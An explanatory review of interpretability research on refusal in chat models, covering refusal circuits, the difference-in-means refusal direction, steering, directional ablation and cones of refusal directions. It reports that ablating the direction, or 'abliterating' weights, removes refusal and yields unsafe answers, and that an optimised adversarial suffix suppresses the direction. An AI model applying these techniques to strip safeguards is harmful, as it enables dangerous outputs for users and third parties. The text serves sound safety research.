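### Heads that trigger a refusal without writing it

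The quickest way to score a head is to see how strongly its own output pushes the final logits towards refusal. Leaving aside a normalisation step, this output attribution is

score of head h = xₕ · (u_refuse − u_answer)

Here xₕ is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The vectors u_refuse and u_answer are the output directions for refusing words and for the first word of an ordinary answer. The score leaves out the head's influence on later heads. Suppose an early head writes 0.1 units towards refusal and causes five later heads to write 2 units each. The early head accounts for about 1% of the total score, although the other 99% depends on it.

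Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found a head of this kind in Qwen3-8B. He compared prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China with control prompts of the same form, using 24 pairs for the search and 120 to confirm the results. The search combined four methods:

1. Output attribution ranked all 1,152 heads. A head in layer 35 came first. Head 17 in layer 17, which later proved to be the best candidate for the trigger, came 149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120.
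2. Directional intervention weakened each candidate head's output along a direction that separates sensitive from control prompts. Frank measured how much this raised the likelihood of the control prompt's answer after the sensitive prompt. The best head, in layer 22, closed 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts. Head 17 in layer 17 came sixth, with 1.8%.
3. Activation interchange, which is activation patching in both directions, tested the ten best heads from the previous step. Head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency.
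4. Knockout removed that head and repeated the output attribution. The contributions of five out of six later heads fell.

Frank calls the early head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. The gate attends to the sensitive word in a sensitive prompt and to punctuation in a control prompt, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. The gate comes just after the layers where a signal for sensitive content forms, which is roughly where one would expect it if it turns a detected topic into a decision about how to respond.

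He repeated the analysis in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the test case was harmful requests. The percentages in the table are shares of the gap between the two prompts.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
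| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. In Qwen3-8B, none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched the gate's combined score. Removing the gate weakened the amplifiers by 10.5% on average, against 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. That second comparison used only 20 prompt pairs.

Removing the gate had much less effect on what the models wrote. In Phi-4-mini, blinded human annotators counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unmodified model and 32 after an intervention on the gate alone. Intervening on five heads in the gate's layer left 30 refusals, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only 8. A mixed group of 26 heads left 14, so adding more heads did not reduce refusals further. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the layers Frank had singled out reduced refusals from 30 in 30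 responses to 29. The Qwen circuit is harder to connect to refusal because that model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts. Its gate seems to move the model away from its ordinary answer, with refusal as one possible result.

The gate had more influence when Frank restored it than when he removed it. Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 prompts written in a substitution cipher, treating them as puzzles. When Frank copied in the gate's activation from the plain version of each prompt, an automatic classifier counted 58 refusals, though no one checked its labels by hand. The same experiment in Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, which is less surprising because that model rarely refused the plain prompts. In Phi-4-mini, the gate appears sufficient for some refusals without being necessary, as the six heads in Llama 2 were.

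Frank's work is the best reply so far to the claim that refusal has no circuit to find. It identifies a sequence in models from three developers, in which later heads partly depend on an earlier one. It also suggests how a search could miss the most informative head. That can't fully explain the failed search in 2024, because Arditi and colleagues also used activation and path patching, which do account for effects on later components.

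The circuit is also far from complete. Frank tested only ten heads for the trigger in Qwen3-8B, and the model's MLP blocks had larger effects than the gate on a related measure. He found candidate heads in each of nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not run the knockout test that would show whether later heads depend on them. His second step used a direction that represents sensitive content, so the circuit search depended on a feature.

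### Whether fine-tuning builds new circuits

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* conjectured that fine-tuning adjusts existing circuits instead of building new ones. It also assumed that refusal develops only during fine-tuning. That assumption was too strong, because base models already refuse some harmful requests, but the conjecture could still be right.

Research on other tasks suggested at the time that fine-tuning leaves a model's existing mechanisms largely in place. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. An ability that seemed lost came back after a few steps of further training on a related task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of the properties of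 things mentioned earlier in a text. Training on arithmetic made a model much better at this, but the same circuit performed the task before and after, and each group of heads kept the same role. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) cites a study in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, was enough to undo safety training.

Studies of refusal itself came later. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) taught small models simple copying tasks and then trained them to refuse one of the tasks. Refusal used the components that had mattered most for copying. This may explain over-refusal, since training a model to refuse one task can make it refuse another that shares the same mechanism.

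*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ran the same search for late-layer neurons in base and chat versions of small Llama and Qwen models. Changing the strength of these neurons in a base model altered the topic or phrasing of its answer but never produced a refusal. Amplifying them in a chat model strengthened refusal. Neurons in a similar place had taken on a new function, which fits with adapted circuitry but is more than a small adjustment.

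Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in a similarly indirect way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers after such training, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. The strongest changes were in the final layers. This suggests the training changed how the model uses its refusal signal but left the signal largely intact.

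Other evidence counts against the conjecture. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had chosen tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned models on maths problems that were initially difficult for them. The circuits' nodes stayed similar, but the connections changed two to three times as much. They describe the result as a new circuit. Refusal lies between the tasks models can already do and those that are difficult for them, since the base models Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of harmful requests.

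Refusal also changes more in post-training than some other properties. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* patched true and false statements in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that factual knowledge mattered in almost the same places in both, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The truthfulness direction also carried over well from the base model, but the refusal direction did not.

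If fine-tuning only strengthened an existing refusal circuit, different training methods should also end up using mostly the same components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found only partial overlap among three methods applied to the same Llama-3.1-8B base model. After plain imitation, one head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it suppressed refusal. After training with written reasoning, an MLP block in layer 31 had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal. The layer 30 head also suppressed refusal after the other two methods, but more weakly than after plain imitation.

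Yu and colleagues followed a refusal circuit through training and found that it changed gradually. The overlap between circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 0.60 with circuits from several steps later. But each search started from the previous circuit, which makes the change look more gradual than it would with independent searches.

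They also trained Llama-3-8B to refuse while changing only the units in its original refusal circuit, and harmful answers on a standard benchmark fell from about 50% to 5.5%. When they changed the same number of random units instead, harmful answers fell to 20.3%. Training the circuit worked better, but training random units still achieved most of the reduction.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities has been hard to find. It also shows that crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of features for a base model and its chat version, can wrongly label a shared concept as new to the chat model. This is a reason for caution about any harmful-request features that seem to form during fine-tuning.

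The conjecture seems about half right. Fine-tuning reuses many of the same parts, but it can change their connections and functions so much that whether the circuit counts as new depends partly on the definition. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the search failed, and redundancy and poor specificity are better explanations. A chat model's refusals have some internal cause, and patching between harmful and harmless prompts should detect it whether training built it or adapted it. The study of entity tracking found a detailed circuit in a model whose fine-tuning had merely strengthened it.

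### Signs of an uninformative attribution

An easy check is to rank the components again on resampled prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, the rankings had a correlation of 0.93 for the Gemma model trained with written reasoning, but only 0.45 and 0.39 for the two versions with many similar components. The effects of the top components in those two versions were still reliably different from zero. When components matter but their order keeps changing, redundancy is a likely cause, and researchers should test the components as a group and put little weight on their order.

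Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. It was useful in Qwen3-8B, where output attribution and activation interchange ranked heads differently because the first finds heads that write the output and the second finds heads that influence it. EAP-IG and relevance patching, however, both try to estimate the effect of patching, yet Li and Subramani found an average correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores for the same example. This kind of disagreement means the circuit is partly a product of the method. The choice of candidate heads can matter just as much. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of Frank's screening methods produced a head in layer 77 and another produced a head in layer 26.

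High faithfulness can also be misleading, because a circuit can faithfully reproduce a model's poor performance. In the maths study by Wang and colleagues, circuits were more than 80% faithful on most tasks before fine-tuning, when the model still did the tasks badly. A researcher studying refusal could check for this by running the same search on a model that rarely refuses. If the search returns an equally faithful circuit with much the same components, the circuit probably explains little about refusal.

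Some effects are also too small to separate from noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. The strongest heads in the study by Maskey and colleagues flipped 6% of over-refusals in a single run. The models and prompts differed, so those flips may not be noise, but ruling that out would take repeated runs.

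Finally, an intervention may change an internal measure without changing the text in the expected way. Frank compared refusals in 96 responses from Phi-4-mini with the change in a signal in its middle layers. The correlation was 0.43 overall, but −0.09 after accounting for which intervention each response had received. The signal helped distinguish interventions that reduced refusal from those that didn't, but did not predict which prompts the model would still refuse. The −0.09 figure is uncertain because three of the five interventions produced almost the same outcome on every prompt.

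## Finding and testing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first searched for the circuit components that cause refusal. When that search stalled, they looked at what the model represents just before it refuses. They suspected that many kinds of harmful request lead to the same intermediate feature, which *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* labels "should refuse". The early layers represent a request for malware differently from a request for a forged passport. On this hypothesis, the model comes to represent both as requests to refuse, and later layers use that feature to produce an apology.

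If every refusal passes through this bottleneck, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Neither test needs a list of components. Redundancy is also much less of a problem, because erasing the feature's direction removes what every head wrote along it. The hypothesis would fail if the model refused fraud and violence through unrelated features, since erasing one feature would leave the other kind of refusal intact.

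### Contrast sets and the difference in means

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as describing two benefits of going to college. They used 32 more of each kind to choose among candidate directions, and separate prompts for the final tests.

They ran each model on these prompts and saved the residual stream at every layer l and at every template token i after the instruction. These tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, so by then the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. The candidate direction for each token and layer is the difference in means:

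r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Here μ is the average activation on the harmful prompts and ν is the average on the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with an average of (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then the difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

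Subtracting averages has a theoretical advantage over training a classifier, as the research group EleutherAI explained in a 2023 blog post. Moving activations along r raises the output of every linear function that predicts the harmful and harmless labels better than a constant guess would, and no other direction guarantees a larger rise in the worst case. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know which concept the model uses, as long as the concept is linear and tracks the labels. But the guarantee also covers functions that track topic or style, so a successful intervention doesn't show which concept it changed.

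Difference-in-means can also be more stable than regularised regression when data are scarce. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions for a different behaviour, answers that derail, on two separate sets of 50 items. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the two regression directions. Both methods separated new items about equally well.

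### Choosing among the candidates

Generating full answers for every candidate would be slow, so Arditi and colleagues used a proxy. They listed the tokens with which each model family usually begins a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and added up their probabilities to get P. Their measure was the log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

This is 0 when P is 50%, about 2.2 when P is 90% and about −2.2 when P is 10%.

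They then tried each candidate on the validation prompts. They chose the one whose removal gave the lowest average metric on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

- Adding the direction had to push the average metric on harmless prompts above 0. This excludes directions that cannot produce refusal.
- Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. This excludes directions whose removal disturbs the model generally.
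- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because directions near the output may simply stand for refusing words.

The whole selection procedure took about an hour for the largest models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) still used this procedure, with the same numbers of prompts and much the same conditions.

The chosen directions came from depths ranging from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. In nine of the 13 models, the best position was the last token of the prompt. In both Llama 3 models it was the marker that ends the user's turn, much like the formatting token where researchers had found a signal in Llama 2 by patching. Some directions only just qualified. For example, adding the one for Llama 3 70B gave an average metric of 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged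 that their method relied on several heuristics and was probably not optimal. They presented the result as proof that such a direction exists.

### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the example above, the activation is (3, 1) and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new vector's projection is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so it has no component along the direction. Ablation doesn't change the component at right angles to the direction.

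Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token and every layer, both before and after each attention and MLP block. If they had removed it at only one layer, later components could have written it back.

To test whether the direction can cause refusal, they added the whole difference in means to the activations on harmless prompts:

x′ = x + r

They did this at every token but only at the layer the direction came from. In the example, (3, 1) becomes (6, 5), and its projection rises from 2.6 to 7.6, slightly above the harmful average of 7. The earlier blog post used a variant that set the projection to the harmful average.

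Both interventions test causation by changing the activations along the refusal direction and checking whether refusal changes too, which a classifier that only reads the activations cannot do. The blog post also reported that in Gemma 7B's middle and late layers, harmful and harmless prompts separated along the single axis on which the activations varied most. The authors called this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but any large difference between the two sets of prompts could produce the same separation, so the interventions are much better evidence.

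### Results in 13 models

The removal test used 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy. Each answer received a refusal score, based on stock refusal phrases, and a safety score from a separate classifier. Across all five model families and at every size tested, models that had refused nearly everything refused far less with the direction removed and began to give unsafe answers.

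The addition test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions in the paper and 128 in the blog post. The models normally answered these, but adding the direction made them refuse. For example, when the prompt asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B's response was that yoga could be dangerous and that nobody should attempt it without proper guidance. The response included a made-up reason for refusing, which suggests that the direction influences the whole answer, not just its first word.

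The authors were not surprised that adding a direction could cause refusal. Earlier researchers had added a harmfulness direction to another model, Vicuna 13B, and raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Stopping refusal in open-ended answers was newer. Other researchers had taken a direction from multiple-choice answers and used it to change the model's multiple-choice responses, but it did not stop the model from refusing in free text.

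If removing the direction had damaged the model generally, the loss of refusal would be weak evidence about refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues therefore compared each model's benchmark scores before and after the removal. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | Layer of the direction | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
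|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Across all 13 models, scores on the benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than 1% on average. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose maths score dropped from 48.1 to 41.8. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse. The drop could also mean that the direction represents something besides refusal.

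Llama 2 fits the bottleneck hypothesis less well. On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, a classifier counted 79.9% of Llama 2 7B's answers as harmful with the direction removed, but only 22.6% when the model also received its default system prompt, which stresses safety. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers about equally often with and without its own system prompt, and giving it Llama 2's prompt made little difference. The system prompt may therefore activate another route to safe answers in Llama 2. The direction may also be a poor match for refusals under a system prompt, since the template used to find it contained none.

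A further experiment changed the prompt instead of the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, the authors took 128 harmful requests and added a string that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal. The activations' component along the refusal direction then fell sharply, to about its level on harmless prompts. With random strings of the same length, it stayed high. This is only a correlation, in one model and with one string, but it suggests that the direction also matters when nobody edits the model's internals.

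### What the direction does not explain

The bottleneck hypothesis let researchers run the same test on many models with little compute. The circuit search in Llama 2 had found six heads that could trigger refusal but were not necessary for it. The refusal direction passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, and researchers did not have to identify the components involved.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents, saying it might be harm, danger or nothing a person would recognise. Their contrast sets could not separate "this is harmful" from "I should refuse", because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. Finding one effective direction also does not rule out others, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several.

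The tests also reveal little about how the model computes the direction from a prompt or turns it into the words of a refusal. Adding the direction skips the computation that normally produces it, and removing it from every layer at once doesn't show which layers matter. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) removes the direction from one layer at a time to narrow down where it matters, but identifying the components that write the direction requires a different method.

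### Prompt sets that differ in more than harmfulness

A difference in means includes every feature that is more common in one set than in the other. For example, if 90% of the harmful prompts but only 10% of the harmless ones concern computers, the direction will include the computing feature at 0.8 of its usual strength. Removing the direction would disturb the model's handling of computing as well as refusal, and a check on everyday harmless prompts might miss the damage because few of them mention computers.

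This is a realistic concern for the original sets. Most of the harmful instructions involve crime or deception, while the harmless ones include grammar exercises and questions about sleep. The causal tests partly address this concern, because a pure topic direction would be unlikely to make a model refuse to discuss yoga. However, they show only that some part of the direction controls refusal.

Matched prompts reduce the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) groups prompts in fours: a request the model should refuse for safety reasons, a similar one it should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, and a control for each. Each control changes the request just enough to remove the reason for refusing, and keeps its topic, key terms and structure. Subtracting each control from its counterpart gives a separate direction for each type of refusal,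 and topic is much less likely to explain these directions. The dataset began with 384 pairs of refusal prompts in 20 topic categories. A language model wrote them, so they may share habits of phrasing.

### Late layers and refusal words

Near the output, a direction can stop a model from producing refusing words without changing its decision. Let W be the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. Leaving aside a normalisation step, ablation after the last layer gives

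W(x − (r̂ · x) r̂) = Wx − (r̂ · x) W r̂

The term W r̂ is a fixed list with one number per token in the vocabulary. Ablation therefore shifts the scores of the same tokens in the same proportions every time, and only the size and sign of the shift depend on the prompt. If those tokens are "sorry" and "cannot", refusal scores will fall even when the model still represents the request as one to refuse. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) derives the exact version of this result, which correctly predicted the first token after ablation on 96.1% of prompts.

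*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies refusals that models give because they may not know the answer. Pushing activations along a late-layer direction changed whether the answer opened with a refusal. But pushing away from refusal did not reveal hidden knowledge, and on questions the model had answered wrongly, no more than 10% of the new answers were correct. The paper concludes that the direction shows where the model commits to a refusal rather than where it computes one.

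Arditi and colleagues' 80% cut-off lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Qwen 72B's direction came from layer 62, just below the limit of 64, so it is more likely to reflect refusal words than Llama 2 70B's direction from layer 21.

### Zero is not the same as absent

Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is not necessarily its normal value on harmless prompts. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average of (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, so ablation would lower the projection of even a typical harmless activation.

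Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found that the reference point used for ablation can matter a great deal. In an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, ablating the direction to zero produced nonsense, but measuring it relative to the average activation on harmless prompts gave coherent text. They also found that a poor choice of layer led to either no effect or nonsense, and that layers near the middle usually worked best.

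Dang and Ngo report similar failures in transformers when they ablated only at the last layer. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, while Gemma-2-9B produced repetitive text on half of its prompts. A failed ablation is weak evidence that a model has no refusal direction, because the ablation may have used the wrong layer or zero point.

### Controls and scoring

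Disturbing a model in almost any way might reduce refusals, so later studies have added controls. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) also ablated sentiment, formality and random directions to check whether the effect was specific to the direction being tested. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give in to users, repeated the ablation with a direction that had failed its validation test. If this had also changed behaviour, ablation would probably have been disrupting the model generally.

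The study of audio models used a more direct check. Ablation also shortens the activation, from 3.16 to 1.8 in the worked example, so the researchers rescaled it to its original length. In a separate run, they ablated the direction and then added back the amount originally present at the point where the model starts to answer. If this restores refusal, losing that amount probably caused the effect.

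Controls don't help if the researcher tunes the intervention on the test prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* acknowledges that in one of its experiments, four of the eight prompts used to choose the ablation strength also appeared in the test.

The methods used to score refusals can also mislead. After ablation, Llama 3 70B agreed to provide proof that the Earth is flat, then explained that it is round, so the answer was safe even though it contained no refusal phrase. Other answers opened with a refusal but then gave harmful content, which is why Arditi and colleagues reported two scores. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that phrase matching works even less well on models that write out their reasoning, and it used a safety classifier instead. But Dang and Ngo found that two standard safety classifiers gave opposite scores to repetitive, collapsed answers, which could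 create a spurious effect of 46 percentage points. Researchers should therefore check that answers are coherent before they treat a fall in refusals as a rise in compliance.

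## Checking what the refusal direction stands for

The prompts that Arditi and colleagues used could not show whether the refusal direction represents harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Later studies looked for cases where a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. They also tested whether other directions control refusal equally well, and whether the same direction controls refusals unrelated to harm.

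### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

Chat models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes can separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied them in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They saved activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused much less often without the formatting tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

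*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines two kinds of mistake, harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. At each position, it compares their activations with those for harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes were closer to the group with the same harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to the group with the same response. The forum version of the paper adds that, among the neighbouring tokens checked, only the last token of the instruction separated both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

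Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could also arise if both positions represent harmfulness and, by the end of the prompt, the model has misclassified the requests it handles wrongly. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions.

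They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model now had to use an agreeable word, instead of a refusing one, to say that a request was harmful. The table shows the typical answers.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
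| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction made the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" in this test, so it does not simply promote refusing words. Both adding and subtracting it changed the answer. These results are good evidence that it influences how the model assesses a request.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". That answer stayed "No", and the answer about the bomb changed to "No", so the direction seems to promote refusing words whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding the direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. However, "No" is both the right answer about the cake and the kind of word the direction promotes, so the test could miss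 a change in judgement.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar split in models that write out their reasoning. On a classification task, subtracting a compliance direction made the models respond that they could not assist, while subtracting a perceived-harmfulness direction made them classify the content as safe.

A harm signal also remains after the refusal direction is removed. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 small models from four families. Four were "abliterated", meaning that other people had edited their weights to remove the refusal direction. A harm direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 98% of the time on average. This rate differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the abliterated models and the ordinary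 chat models.

But a direction can detect harm without the model using it. In the datasets Llorente-Saguer used for fitting, the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so punctuation alone would have separated them nearly perfectly if it had not been removed. The direction also depended on how the activations were combined. Taking each dimension's maximum across the prompt gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one at the last token, and removing the last-token direction had almost no effect on detection from the maxima. Llorente-Saguer cautions that the two directions could be separate features or two views of one feature. The maxima are also artificial, since they combine values from different tokens into a vector that may not occur at any token.

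### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have only one refusal direction by searching for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The search started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages. The training rewarded directions that produced refusals when added and stopped them when removed, and penalised directions whose removal changed answers to harmless prompts.

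The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as or better than the difference-in-means direction, and had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured on this test therefore probably came from parts of their direction that are not needed for refusal.

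Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of effective directions, which they call concept cones. Given perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ, the cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two arrows, b₁ and b₂, at right angles. The mixture 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ is inside the cone, while b₁ − b₂ is outside because it would push towards refusal along one arrow and away from it along the other. The training was meant to make every direction inside the cone control refusal, including the mixtures.

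They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller Qwen models did. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

A single axis could produce a cone, so a cone doesn't by itself imply several mechanisms. Suppose later layers respond to only one axis, and the model refuses when the activation's component along it exceeds 6. On a harmful prompt, the activation lies along this axis and has length 10. Two perpendicular directions each lie at 45 degrees to the axis. Removing either one halves the component to 5, which stops the refusal. A larger set of perpendicular directions would have to divide up the same 10, so the average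 direction would remove less, and the cone would weaken as it gained dimensions.

### Independence under intervention

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along r and 4 along a perpendicular direction v. Removing v leaves the component along r at 3. But if the next layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r, the latter would normally grow to 5, and without v it stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the difference-in-means direction and a trained direction perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

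They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating μ, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating λ, μ)

Two directions are independent if removing one does not change how strongly the other is present anywhere in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions one at a time, with a penalty for dependence measured at the last token of harmful prompts. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found earlier. Several suppressed refusal much better than random vectors, although later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several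 layers brought no such gain.

This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but it isn't conclusive, because several directions that each overlap partly with one axis would also have a larger effect together. The model also produced the example answers and refusals used as training targets with the difference-in-means direction removed or added, so the search favoured directions that reproduce that direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited how distinct the directions could be. The search also finds directions that can control refusal, whether or not the model normally relies on them.

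The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two nearly perpendicular directions that control refusal for two categories of harm, and reports steering them separately. The post acknowledges that its evidence does not yet prove that directions with different geometry have different causes.

### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of its 11 refusal categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, directions for different categories mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from separate samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise. The directions for safety and content policy formed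 one cluster, and those for limited abilities and unclear requests formed another.

Two refusal directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 without sharing any mechanism, because most of these directions are computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the two refusal averages are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5. Interventions are therefore more informative here than angles.

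The steering test used 200 prompts, selected so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The paper concludes that the directions act as a single control knob. But at this strength the model refuses almost everything, so the directions' refusal rates could differ little. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where adding it left refusals at 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, about where they started.

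The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma attributed every refusal of a harmful request to its own nature or abilities. When steered along the direction for inappropriate topics, it always cited safety or ethics. In Llama and Qwen, the first direction produced safety explanations most often, so the link between a direction and the reasons given depends on the model.

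To explain these results, the paper used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into learned features. It found a small core of features common to many categories and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. Suppose the direction for category A is c + s_A and the one for category B is c + s_B, where c is the shared core and all three parts are perpendicular and equally long. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding either one also adds c. Steering with the average of ten refusal features from one category produced much the same increase in refusals, while random features had a much weaker effect.

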